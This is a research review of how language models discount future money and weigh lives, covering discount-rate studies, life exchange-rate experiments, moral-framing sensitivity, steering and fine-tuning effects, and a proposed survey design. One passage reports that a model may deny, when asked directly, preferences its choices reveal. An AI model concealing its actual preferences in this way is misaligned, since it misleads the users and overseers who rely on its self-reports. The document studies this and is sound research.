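The consistency scores were high. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below 0.80, and newer models tended to score higher. Giving the user one of 36 different names made almost no difference, while the choice of model accounted for 98% of the variation. But a name has no bearing on the decision, so this is an easy test to pass. We can learn little from it about how a model would behave if it were imitating a person instead of helping one.

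Models were also more patient than people in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026), which used a standard 27-item questionnaire from psychology. With delay measured in days, the human comparison group had a k of about 0.013, and the models' values were three to eight times lower. Reasoning before answering made a model with 4 billion parameters less patient and one from the same family with 8 billion more patient.

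### New models or new methods

Between 2023 and 2026, the finding changed from models being less patient than people to models being more patient. The models changed a great deal in that time, but so did the questions and the people used for comparison. The table converts the results to a common delay of half a year and treats GPT-4's first payment, which was a month away, as immediate.

| Who chose | Source | Sum in half a year that matches $100 now |
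|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, imitating a survey participant | Goli and Singh | $148 |
| People in earlier dollar studies | Cited by Goli and Singh | $102 to $114 |
| Models answering the 27-item questionnaire | Rios-Sialer and colleagues | $130 to $179 |
| People answering the 27-item questionnaire | Rios-Sialer and colleagues | $337 |
| 16 models, choosing for a user | Fish and colleagues | $102 to $106 |

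GPT-4's result from 2023 falls within the range of the 2026 models' results. GPT-4 looked impatient because the people it was compared with wanted at most $114, while the later models looked patient because the people they were compared with wanted $337. On this evidence, the reversal came more from the human comparison groups than from the models. The two groups faced different sums and delays, so the difference between them doesn't show that people became less patient.

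The rows for newer models also differ widely from each other. Half a year's wait was worth $2 to $6 when a model was choosing for a user and $30 to $79 on the questionnaire. The two methods were used on different models, and the questionnaire results include small ones, so the gap can't all be attributed to the method.

The method still matters, however, when the model stays the same. GPT-4's estimated rate fell by roughly a third when it reasoned before answering. Recent models can also give very impatient answers. In the eight-question task, DeepSeek and Qwen3 made choices that implied discount rates of several hundred per cent a year, and both described their answers as imitations of people. The task involved only pennies, and people also discount small sums more steeply than large ones.

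The task was also too coarse to detect a patient model. Models that discounted at 5% and 80% a year would both switch at the second question, where three weeks of waiting turns 19 cents into 20. Switching at the third question implies a rate of at least 89%.

Comparing models under a single method gives a fairer idea of how much they have changed. In the tests by Fish and colleagues, the discount rate fell from 6.7% for GPT-4o to 4.9% for GPT-5, and from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus. It rose from 7.4% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The gap between GPT-4's 78% and GPT-4o's 6.7% is more than ten times as large as any of these shifts.

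So differences in method probably explain most of the change in the measured rates, though the case would be stronger if someone had given GPT-4 the later question or asked GPT-5 to imitate a survey participant. But the newer models are more consistent. GPT-3.5 ignored the interest rate, and six of the nine models that Ross and colleagues tested had no usable discount curve, whereas nearly all of the models in *EconEvals* had one.

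### Choices that no discount rate can explain

The high consistency scores of leading models do not extend to smaller ones. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) varied the delay and the premium for waiting (the percentage by which the later sum exceeded the earlier one), then fitted a surface that gives the probability of waiting for each combination. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 needed a smaller premium for a longer delay, whereas anyone who discounts should need a larger one.

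If a model requires a 10% premium to wait a year but 20% to wait a month, its choices imply that $100 in a year is worth more than $100 in a month. No positive discount rate, constant or falling, allows that. This model had its reasoning mode switched on, which Tak and colleagues had found generally makes choices more coherent. The 8-billion-parameter version did require larger premiums for longer delays, although it discounted only weakly over short ones.

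Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models consider when money arrives if the date obviously matters. They wrote 960 investment prompts that offered $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts also set a deadline. If it was between one and five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, so the model should always choose it.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without a reasoning mode chose the ten-year sum in about half of these cases. Its choice depended on the order in which the options appeared, and multiplying the larger sum by five made practically no difference. Pooling the results from both orders can make this failure look like indifference.

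Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time: Anthropic's Claude models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The smaller Claude models reached 95% by using a crude two-way rule that failed at longer time horizons.

The deadline test measures reasoning rather than patience, so a model could fail it and still have a steady discount rate. The Qwen3 model that failed kept making the same choice when the researchers swapped the options and set no deadline. But this consistency doesn't prove that the model is patient. Without a deadline, anyone who discounts at less than 17% a year should take even the smallest of the ten-year sums, so a model could look patient by always choosing the bigger number.

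### Changing the rate from inside

Researchers can also alter a model's choices without changing the question. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) recorded the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model while it read pairs of short-term and long-term answers. One pair contrasted what a team could deliver in the next 30 days with the position it wanted in ten years. They subtracted the average activations for the short-term answers from the average for the long-term ones to get a direction. They then added this direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it from them, while the model wrote. They call this steering.

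None of the training pairs required the model to choose between sums of money. To test whether the effect carried over to such choices, the researchers posed as a user who had been offered one sum now or another later, and asked, "What should I choose?" The later sum was between 1 and 100 times the earlier one, and the delay ranged from one hour to ten years.

| Steering | Average multiple needed to wait | Share of replies that chose the later sum |
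|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | 8.34 | 36% |
| None | 2.67 | 55% |
| Towards the long term | 1.12 | 80% |

The multiples are averages over all the delays, so they can't be converted into yearly rates, but the results for the ten-year delay can. With the strongest steering towards the short term, the model took the money now even when the later sum was 100 times as large, which implies a discount rate of at least 46% a year. With the strongest steering towards the long term, it chose to wait for less than 1.8 times as much, which implies a rate under 6%. Steering one model on one question therefore produced a gap that covers most of the difference between the impatient models of 2023 and the patient ones of 2025.

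Adding a random direction of the same size had a smaller effect with no consistent sign, so the result doesn't come just from disturbing the model. The original direction may represent more than time, because long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, and Mráz and Shenk did not separate these qualities from time. The strongest changes were also very large, between a third and two-thirds of the normal size of the activations in the layers they measured.

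Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a similar effect in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where steering raised the relative odds of a long-term answer by a factor of 3.4. When they steered more strongly, the model's writing got worse. They had traced the model's choices about time to its middle and upper layers, but steering did not work best in the layers where they could most easily read off whether an answer was short-term or long-term.

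Steering is weaker evidence against a stable discount rate than the size of its effects suggests. A drug that makes a patient person impatient doesn't show that their patience was never real. Steering does show that something inside these models affects choices about delay across quite different questions, which would be surprising if the models generated each answer from scratch. The instability that matters to an ordinary user comes from the wording of the request, such as telling DeepSeek-reasoner that it is a finance minister, which takes one sentence and no access to the model's activations.

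## How language models weigh lives, with and without a delay

Researchers have measured how language models value delayed money and how they weigh one group's lives against another's, but they have rarely studied delay and lives together. In the best-known experiment on lives, the model chooses between groups of people from different countries, with no delay before anyone is saved.

### From choices to an exchange rate

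Mazeika and colleagues used forced choice for lives as well as for money. One option might save 500 people from one country who would otherwise die of a terminal illness, and the other might save 600 people from another country. The model had to choose which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. The researchers asked most questions ten times and pooled the replies from both orders of the options.

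They then gave every outcome a score, called its utility. They assumed that an outcome's utility varies from one reply to the next, around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that a model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two variances add up to 1, a gap of 0.5 between the means implies that the model chooses x in 69% of its replies, and a gap of 1 implies 84%. The fitting procedure looks for the means and variances that best reproduce all the choices at once.

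This gives a separate utility for each number of people from each country. For each country X, the researchers drew a curve through these utilities:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Here N is the number of people saved, b is the utility of saving one person from that country, and a determines how much utility rises with N. Because the curve is logarithmic, saving 10 people instead of 1 adds as much utility as saving 1,000 instead of 100.

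The exchange rate is the number of people from country Y whose rescue has the same utility as saving one person from country X. If both curves have the same a, it is

exchange rate = e^((b_X − b_Y) / a)

so a rate of 10 requires a gap between the curves of 2.3 times a.

Dividing by a makes the exchange rate very sensitive to how much the model's choices depend on the number of people saved. Suppose a model chooses the Japanese group over an equally large American group in 69% of its replies, a gap of 0.5. If a is 1, the exchange rate is 1.6 American lives for one Japanese life. If a is 0.25, it is 7.4. The preference between equal groups is the same in both cases, but in the second the model's choices depend less on how many people each option saves. The American surveys had a similar problem, because some respondents may have disregarded the numbers.

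### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

In GPT-4o's choices, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. Lives in Pakistan ranked above lives in China, which ranked well above lives in the United States. One atheist life was worth about ten Christian lives. Mazeika and colleagues called these results morally concerning and noted that the model may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly.

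None of these tests contains a delay, so an exchange rate of ten between countries implies nothing about how GPT-4o would weigh future lives.

The largest models' choices were at least consistent, with circular preferences (x over y, y over z, but z over x) less than 1% of the time across a broader set of 500 outcomes. The utilities also partly predicted what models wrote when they could answer freely. When asked, for example, which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are several paintings, but there are still many answers the utilities don't predict.

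### A reworded question, and time to reason

A critic who reran the experiment with the released code objected that models asked which state of the world they prefer might be comparing two pieces of news rather than choosing between rescues. Hearing that an American has been saved from malaria is partly bad news, because it suggests that malaria has reached the United States. Someone could therefore prefer to hear that a Nigerian had been saved without valuing American lives less.

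The critic made the choice explicit by adding to each option what would happen to the other group. Instead of 600 Christians saved or 500 Muslims saved, the new options were 600 Christians saved and 500 Muslims dead, or 500 Muslims saved and 600 Christians dead. The two versions mean the same thing if the original question was about which group to rescue.

| GPT-4o's exchange rates | Original wording | Reworded |
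|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Nigerian lives equal to one Japanese life | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Muslim lives equal to one atheist life | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The rankings stayed the same, but the rates moved much closer to one. The new wording removed about 70% of the gap between Japanese and American lives and about 80% of the gap between atheist and Christian lives, measured on the logarithmic scale of the fitted curves. Even with the original wording, the rerun gave 6.2 American lives instead of the published ten.

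The paper's lead author replied that the researchers had meant the model to compare two states of the world, as if it had heard news of each. Making the options mutually exclusive changes the states being compared, so the utilities need not match. The lead author also pointed out that the malaria example doesn't apply to the actual questions, which mentioned only terminal illness, and that occurs everywhere.

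This argument is a fair defence of the method but a weak defence of the headline result. Most readers would take "willing to trade off" ten American lives for one Japanese life to mean that the model would let ten people die to save one. A preference between two pieces of news doesn't show that, and when the question stated the deaths explicitly, GPT-4o's rate was less than two to one.

The lead author also said that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one, and compared the two sets of answers to fast and slow thinking in people. The reply gave no figures. If the result holds, the rate of ten describes a model that has to answer immediately with a single letter. That rate still matters for systems that make quick decisions without reasoning, but it is a poor guide to the advice a user would get from a model that reasons first.

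To test whether their results held under other changes, Mazeika and colleagues had translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options, varied the phrasing, and placed questions among pages of unrelated software code. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. But the outcomes in their paper range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and a correlation across such a wide range mostly reflects the largest gaps. It can stay high even when a small gap, such as the one between Japanese and American lives, shrinks by more than half.

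A blogger later applied a similar method to newer models and again found large differences between groups, though Grok 4 Fast weighed people almost equally across race and sex. In a test about immigration, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other group but ranked "illegal aliens" second from last, although both phrases refer to the same people. The method therefore measures, at least in part, how a model responds to a label.

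### Moral questions asked in several ways

Models are also sensitive to wording in questions with fixed numbers of lives. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. An earlier study found that an OpenAI reasoning model was more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person for five, and suggested that smarter models might be becoming more utilitarian. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the question with four models and added three new versions of it.

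The original version named the trolley problem without describing it and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" The other versions replaced "Yes or No" with "No or Yes", described the situation in full, or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The table gives the share of replies in favour of pulling the lever.

| Model | Original | Answers swapped | Described in full | Morally permissible? |
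|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |

GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of its replies to the original question, apparently because someone was asking for advice, so its 14% does not mean that it usually opposed pulling the lever. When given the full description, it always chose to save five.

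A score of 100% can also be misleading. GPT-4o-mini still answered "Yes" when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No", so at least some of its apparent preference for saving the greater number may be a tendency to agree.

The models' answers to the same question also varied. On March 5, 2026, GPT-4o answered yes to the original question in 30% of 1,000 replies. Nine days later, the same version of the model answered yes in 14% of 100 replies, a drop too large to be explained by chance. Himmelreich suspected changes to OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model. The critic of the exchange rates had seen similar variation when GPT-4o-mini chose between receiving $30 and saving a life. Some batches favoured the money and others strongly favoured the life, while the lead author always saw the model choose the life.

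The models' answers depended on more than the number of lives saved. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone in front of it. Pushing still saves five people and kills one, but GPT-4o did not endorse it under any wording. o3-mini endorsed it in 2% of its replies to the original question and in 71% when the question described the situation. Himmelreich concluded that moral tests using a single prompt on a single date are unreliable.

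That conclusion matters even more for measuring a discount rate than for the trolley problem. A change of wording that moves support from 14% to 100% could also move an indifference point a long way. Frederick showed that wording also strongly affects people's choices about future lives, so the problem is not unique to models.

In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 23 models on 14 dilemmas from areas such as medicine, finance and war, each framed in four ways. Two framings were statements that someone should or should not take an action, which the model had to agree or disagree with. The other two put the goal first, in forms such as "save X even if Y". For each framing, Elkins and Chun calculated how often the model's answers amounted to endorsing the action, then subtracted the lowest rate from the highest. A model whose highest rate is 90% and lowest is 30% scores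 0.6, and one that always endorses the action or always rejects it scores zero.

The average was 0.52. Some models supported an action in 80% to 97% of their replies even when the proposal was that someone should not take it, which suggests that they failed to process the word "not". The small open models were more than twice as inconsistent as the commercial ones. The average may overstate the problem somewhat, because a person could reasonably accept "should do it" but reject "even if" as too strong, though this wouldn't explain replies that ignore the word "not".

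Reasoning made models more consistent in only some cases. Turning on reasoning lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's score from 0.77 to 0.23 on business dilemmas, but raised it from 0 to 0.57 on war dilemmas and left it near 0.1 on medical ones. So even if reasoning brings exchange rates closer to one, researchers can't assume it will also make choices about future lives stable.

### Dilemmas about the short and long term

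Some studies address time more directly, though they don't ask models to trade lives. In *Right vs. Right*, Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) tested 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas in which two worthwhile values conflict. One of the four conflicts was between the short term and the long term. Two older models wrote the dilemmas and the possible actions.

The researchers asked the models about each dilemma in four ways and counted a preference only if a model made the same choice every time. They also left out nine models that were too inconsistent. The models chose the long-term action in 84% of the remaining cases.

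This seems to fit newer models' patience about money, but a sample dilemma suggests another explanation. A software developer can cut corners to meet a deadline or take the time to make the product secure. "Cutting corners" sounds wrong, so a model could choose the secure option because it is more conscientious. Someone who discounts heavily might also choose it, since the security problems could appear within months.

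The dilemmas also don't vary the size of the benefit or the length of the delay, so they can't identify an indifference point. When Yuan and colleagues added a bad outcome to the action a model had chosen and a good one to the alternative, GPT-4o switched in only 5.6% of all dilemmas. They interpreted this as following principles regardless of consequences. Another possible explanation is that the added outcomes were already obvious. For example, telling a model that hurried software may contain bugs gives it little reason to reconsider.

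Stating a priority had a much larger effect. When the prompt stated that the value a model had rejected was more important, Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its choice in 83% of dilemmas and GPT-4o in 71%. The models' preference for the long term is better described as a default than as a fixed commitment, since one sentence can usually reverse it.

*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) divides time more finely. It asks a model to score the effects of adopting and of rejecting a policy, such as universal healthcare or longer prison sentences, in each five-year period over the next 30 years. The scores could show when the model predicts the benefits will arrive, but a lower score for the last five years might mean either that the model predicts smaller benefits by then or that it gives those benefits less weight. Telling these apart would require fixing the number of lives saved in advance.

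### Impartial concern

A model that gives every person's wellbeing equal weight should have no pure time preference. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) measured a general form of this impartiality in 15 models with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire on which people rate their agreement with moral statements from 1 to 7.

Five of its nine statements concern impartial beneficence, a willingness to help others as much as possible even when this requires personal sacrifice. One is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need if it could do a great deal of good elsewhere. The other four concern instrumental harm, such as allowing innocent people to die if this saves more people overall. The researchers listed the answers in different orders and formats, let the models reason, and averaged the ratings.

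They concluded that most models endorse impartial beneficence more strongly than the public does, and reject instrumental harm more strongly. The first finding came mainly from smaller models. Google's small Gemma model averaged 6.1 on impartial beneficence, compared with 3.65 for the public. GPT-4 averaged 3.64, almost the same as the public, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged about 3.1. The results were similar for nine models that also rated 90 new statements.

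Marraffini and colleagues define utilitarianism as impartiality across time as well as space, but a score on this scale cannot be converted into a discount rate. A model could rate highly the statement that people should give away their spare money and still answer that the money should go to people alive today. Rating a statement also requires no sacrifice, just as Americans gave up nothing when they scored their concern for distant generations.

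The low scores for instrumental harm may matter when researchers phrase a question about time. "Choose which programme to fund" and "choose which group will die" describe the same budget decision, but the second sounds more like harming someone, so a model might refuse to answer it. However, spelling out the deaths made GPT-4o's exchange rates more equal, so the clearer wording also has advantages.

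### Training that changes a model's view of future people

Developers can also change what a model says about future people, perhaps without meaning to. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment that further trained GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 on 6,000 short stories. In each story, one character argues either that protecting future generations should be a priority or that people alive today should come first. Small details, such as a sweatshirt or a cup, show which university the character is associated with.

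In one set of stories, the characters who favoured the future had links to elite universities such as Yale, while those who favoured the present had links to less prestigious ones such as Wichita State. A second set reversed this, and a third assigned the universities at random. All three sets used the same arguments, with 3,000 stories for each side.

The researchers then asked the models 16 open questions, such as whether future people matter as much as people alive now. They also showed the models 24 pairs of fictional charities and asked which charity in each pair a user should support. The table shows how often the models favoured the future.

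| Training stories | GPT-4.1, open questions | GPT-4.1, charities | Kimi-K2.6, open questions | Kimi-K2.6, charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| Universities at random | 27.5% | 69.2% | 61.3% | 63.4% |
| Elite characters favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| Elite characters favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% | 61.8% | 68.5% |

The three trained versions of each model differ only in which characters came from elite universities. For GPT-4.1, that difference alone raised the share of future-focused answers to the open questions from 21% to 55%. The researchers think this happened because a model's usual persona resembles people from elite universities, so the model learns more from those characters.

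The stories themselves had the largest effect on the charity choices. Although half of them argued for the present and half for the future, they made both models recommend future-focused charities far more often. When the universities were random, GPT-4.1's rate rose from 16% to 69%, and Kimi-K2.6's rose by a similar amount.

It is hard to tell how much of this concerns the value of future lives. One pair of charities was a malaria programme that saves about one child for every few thousand dollars and a project to detect dangerous new pathogens, whose effectiveness depends on whether they emerge in the coming decades. A donor who counts all lives equally could easily choose the malaria programme because its results are more certain. The descriptions don't vary the number of lives or the delay while holding everything else constant.

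The open questions have the same problem. Some are about the moral importance of future people, but others are about whether anyone can predict the distant future or whether numerical estimates of catastrophic risk are informative. A model could become more future-focused on this measure if its answers expressed more confidence in forecasts. Before the training, GPT-4.1 often discussed both sides, so its 25% doesn't mean that the other 75% of its answers favoured the present.

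Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73% to 91%. If researchers measure a model's discount rate for lives, the result will apply only to the version they tested, because further training on a few thousand texts could change the rate.

### No direct test of present and future lives

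We found no experiment that varied both the delay and the number of lives, and so no published estimate of how many lives in 25 years a language model treats as equal to 100 lives now.

Results for money, such as those of Rios-Sialer and colleagues, can't fill this gap, because a saved life earns no interest. A model could, without contradiction, discount money at 5% a year and lives at zero, or it could discount lives much more steeply because it imitates the survey respondents.

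The method for measuring exchange rates would need little adjustment to measure a discount rate. A researcher could fit one curve to the utilities of saving different numbers of people now and another to the utilities of saving them in 25 years. But the discount rate would still depend heavily on a, which describes how the model responds to the number of people saved. A model that chose the present group over an equally large future group in 69% of its replies would have an annual discount rate of 2% if a were 1, and 8% if a were 0.25.

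The ambiguity about news could also be worse for future lives than for foreign ones. News that 200 people will be saved in 25 years implies that 200 people will be in danger then. A model might prefer news of 100 people saved today because medicine might have removed the later danger by then. The question would have to make clear that the people in either group will die if the model does not choose them. Even then, the model might not treat this as certain. Nearly half of the Marylanders who always chose the earlier programme doubted it.

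## Putting human and model answers on one scale

Surveys of people report how many lives saved later people value as much as one saved now, while studies of language models often report k, the constant in the hyperbolic discounting formula, for choices about money. Converting one measure into the other takes a line of arithmetic, but it is harder to tell whether the result is meaningful.

### From k to lives

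On the 27-item money questionnaire that Rios-Sialer and colleagues used, Claude, Gemini and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model all had a k of 0.0016 a day. (They probably share this figure because the questionnaire sorts respondents into a small number of bands.) The formula then gives money a year away a weight of

1 / (1 + 0.0016 × 365) = 1 / 1.584 = 0.63

A model with this k treats $158 in a year as equal to $100 now, a discount rate of ln(1.584), or 46% a year. The human comparison group had a k of about 0.013, which makes money a year away worth 17% of its face value now, a rate of 175%. The model therefore discounts future money far less steeply than these people did, but far more steeply than a bank or pension fund would.

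Over 25 years the formula gives 1 + 0.0016 × 365 × 25, or about 16 future units for one unit now. Over 100 years it gives about 59. The Maryland medians for the same periods were 6 and 44 lives. Anyone who read "units" as "lives" would conclude that the model discounts future lives more heavily than Marylanders did.

The numbers don't support that conclusion. The questionnaire's longest delay is about six months, and the calculation covers a period 50 to 200 times as long, so the result depends almost entirely on the choice of formula. If the model discounted at a constant 46% instead, it would still treat $158 in a year as equal to $100 now, but it would need nearly 100,000 units in 25 years, rather than 16 units, to match one unit now.

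The surveys show that the same extrapolation fails for people. With a k of 0.013, the formula predicts that people would value saving one life now as much as saving 120 lives in 25 years, or about 475 in 100 years. Those predictions are roughly 19 and 11 times the Maryland medians. The k and the medians come from different groups of people, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

There is also no single discount rate that applies to everything a person values. *Why wait?* (2026) points out that food perishes while money can earn interest, so someone with a single underlying rate will seem to discount food more steeply than money. Neither spoilage nor interest applies to a saved life.

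Even for money, the model's k depends on how it is measured. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also varied the later sum to find the point at which the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model changed its answer. They found one for only 8 of the 27 questions, and the median k for those was 0.057, about 36 times the questionnaire's figure. With that k, the formula makes one unit now equal to 521 units in 25 years, instead of 16.

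### The same question for people and models

A fair comparison would ask a model the Maryland question itself. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison on another subject in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and about 2,900 Americans the same pairs of life stories, which differed in income, age at death and other details, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. They used the same method for both to estimate how much income they would trade for a longer life or an easier job. GPT-5.4's valuations were within 50% of the human ones when it answered directly, but differed by 50% to 150% when it reasoned first.

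In the questions about future lives, Program A would always save 100 people now, and Program B would save a varying number after 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 years. Twelve numbers would be enough if most were near the bottom of the range: 50, 100, 110, 125, 150, 200, 300, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000. The steps there need to be small because someone who discounts at 3% a year needs only 116 lives in five years to match 100 now. Including 50 makes it possible to detect negative discount rates.

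Each question should appear with the two programmes in both orders. People in the life-story study slightly favoured whichever story they saw first. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it favoured the second story about five times as strongly as people favoured the first, but when it reasoned, it favoured the first. A researcher who used only one order could mistake this order effect for a preference about time.

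The test also needs several wordings. One could follow the Maryland question closely, and another could state that the people in the other group will die. A third should avoid the wording of the published surveys, because a model may have learned their results from its training text. Abdel Haq and colleagues dealt with this problem by questioning GPT-5.4 before they published their human results. In every version, the number of people who will die later should match the number Program B can save. The Maryland follow-up question did not ensure this match.

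Every wording should make the same request, though. When Mazyaki and colleagues questioned models about money, some explained their choices as imitations of typical people. Abdel Haq and colleagues deliberately prompted GPT-5.4 to answer as a person would. To test how a model itself weighs lives, researchers must ask for its own choice. Testing how well it predicts the public's choices would be a separate experiment.

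Half of the questions should leave the chance of success unstated, as the Maryland survey did. The other half should state that both programmes are certain to work and that nothing else will save either group. If a model chooses the later programme only when it saves at least 300 lives in the first version, but 120 in the second, most of its apparent discount comes from doubt that the later programme will work or be needed. The same comparison would work for people, at least those who believe the statement.

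Finally, the model should answer half of the questions immediately and reason before answering the rest. Researchers would also have to read the reasoning. In one reply about money, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was playing a heroin user. It wrote that it would prefer $14 today, then gave "later" as its answer. Without that role, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week because the money would be available for "immediate needs".

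Combining twelve numbers, five delays, two orders, three wordings, two levels of certainty and two ways of answering gives 1,440 questions. Asking a model each question 20 times would produce 28,800 replies, as many as Rios-Sialer and colleagues collected from 30 models in their deadline test. Collecting human answers would be harder because each person can answer only a few questions. It would also require a new sample, since the Maryland respondents answered by telephone in 1990 and were not asked most of these versions.

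Before fitting a formula, researchers should check that a model chooses Program B more often as the program saves more people. If the model discounts future lives, it should also choose Program B less often as the delay grows. Tak and colleagues found that most of the models they tested on choices about money did not show the expected pattern, even when several of them reasoned first. The published results should include any models that fail these checks.

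### What the answers could look like

The table uses invented numbers for four imaginary models. It shows how many later lives each model would treat as equal to 100 lives now.

| Delay | No discounting | Exponential, 3% a year | Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 a year | Always chooses now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 100 | 116 | 200 | None |
| 10 years | 100 | 135 | 300 | None |
| 25 years | 100 | 212 | 600 | None |
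| 50 years | 100 | 448 | 1,100 | None |
| 100 years | 100 | 2,009 | 2,100 | None |

The exponential and hyperbolic models give nearly the same number of lives at 100 years, but at 25 years the hyperbolic model's number is almost three times as large. Researchers could not distinguish between the models by testing only one delay.

The model that always chooses to save lives now has no indifference point, but a respondent with a very high discount rate can give the same answers at long delays. Refusing 10,000 lives in 100 years implies only that the discount rate is above 4.6% a year, which is not far above the Maryland median. Refusing 10,000 lives in five years implies a rate above 92% a year. If a model does that, its answers probably don't depend on the numbers.

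Readers could also mistake the model with no discount for one that discounts future lives. When both programmes save 100 people, they are equally good without a discount, and the model might always choose the present one. Its choice when Program B saves 110 people is more informative.

### One model is one respondent

Twenty replies from a model can match the median human answer without reproducing the spread of human answers, so they aren't equivalent to answers from 20 people. In Maryland, 51% of people chose to save 100 lives now (Program A) over 500 in 25 years (Program B). A model that always gave the majority's answer would choose Program A in all 20 replies when Program B saved 500 people, and Program B in all 20 when it saved 1,000. Its indifference point could match the human median of about 640. But its replies would not reflect the 38% who still chose Program A over 4,000 later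 lives, or the people with negative discount rates.

If a model chooses Program A in 14 of 20 replies, the reverse mistake is to conclude that 70% of some group prefers it. Asking one Marylander the same question 20 times would show how consistent her answers are, but not what her neighbours prefer.

Giving the model a different person to play each time only partly helps. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o answer opinion questions as people of various ages, incomes and political parties. When they asked the same imaginary person a question 50 times, the model gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. That might just mean the imaginary person had firm views. The more serious problem is that the pooled answers matched a real survey poorly, with an error of 0.46 on a scale from 0 (identical) to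 1 (no overlap).

Varying the order and wording reduced the error to 0.36. Asking the model to estimate the distribution of the public's answers reduced it to 0.22. For future lives, a researcher could ask a model what share of Americans would choose each programme, but this would measure the model's knowledge of Americans, not how its own answers weigh lives.

Models are worse at predicting individuals. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) compared four models with statistical methods fitted to real answers from two large surveys of attitudes and values. None of the models beat the best statistical method, and using a larger model did not solve the problem.

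GPT-5.4 did predict a random person's choice between life stories better than another person's choice did. This is compatible with the other results, because the majority's preference is a good guess at a stranger's choice even though it contains no information about disagreement. Giving GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, family situation and attitudes, including attitudes to time, did not meaningfully improve its predictions.

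It makes sense to compare a model's indifference point with the human median, but not to compare the variation in its replies with the variation among people. Testing 30 models would give a sample of 30 at most, and the effective sample would probably be smaller because developers train models on much of the same text.

### Which human figure to use

Suppose a model's answers imply that saving 200 lives in 25 years is as good as saving 100 now, which is a discount rate of 2.8% a year. That rate can look patient or impatient, depending on the human rate it is compared with. The rates in the table are compounded annually.

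| Human figure | Matches 100 now, 25 years | Matches 100 now, 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Public median, Maryland | 640 | 4,400 |
| Official rate of 7% | 540 | 87,000 |
| Official rate of 3% | 210 | 1,900 |
| 2%, which most surveyed experts accept | 160 | 720 |
| Economists' median pure time preference, 0.5% | 113 | 165 |
| Philosophers' median pure time preference, 0.075% | 102 | 108 |
| No pure time preference | 100 | 100 |

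This model would look patient beside the Maryland public and impatient beside the philosophers.

The expert figures come from *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023), a survey about the discount rate governments should use for effects more than 100 years away. The median answer was 2.0% among economists and 2.4% among philosophers. A rate of 2% was acceptable to 77% of the economists and 10 of the philosophers, but only 11 philosophers answered that question. Of the 29 philosophers surveyed, 14 gave no numbers, and philosophers were generally much more reluctant than economists to reduce the issue to a few parameters. The answers are also fairly old, since the economists gave theirs in 2014 and the philosophers in 2016 and 2017.

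The two groups reached similar rates for different reasons. Economists often break the social discount rate into parts with the Ramsey rule:

rate = δ + ηg

Here δ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth in consumption, and η describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The median δ was 0.5% for the economists and 0.075% for the philosophers, and the median η was 1 and 1.25. If consumption grows by 1.5% a year, the rule gives a discount rate of 2.0% for the economists and 1.95% for the philosophers. The philosophers had less pure time preference, but they put more weight on equality, which counts against future generations if those generations will be richer.

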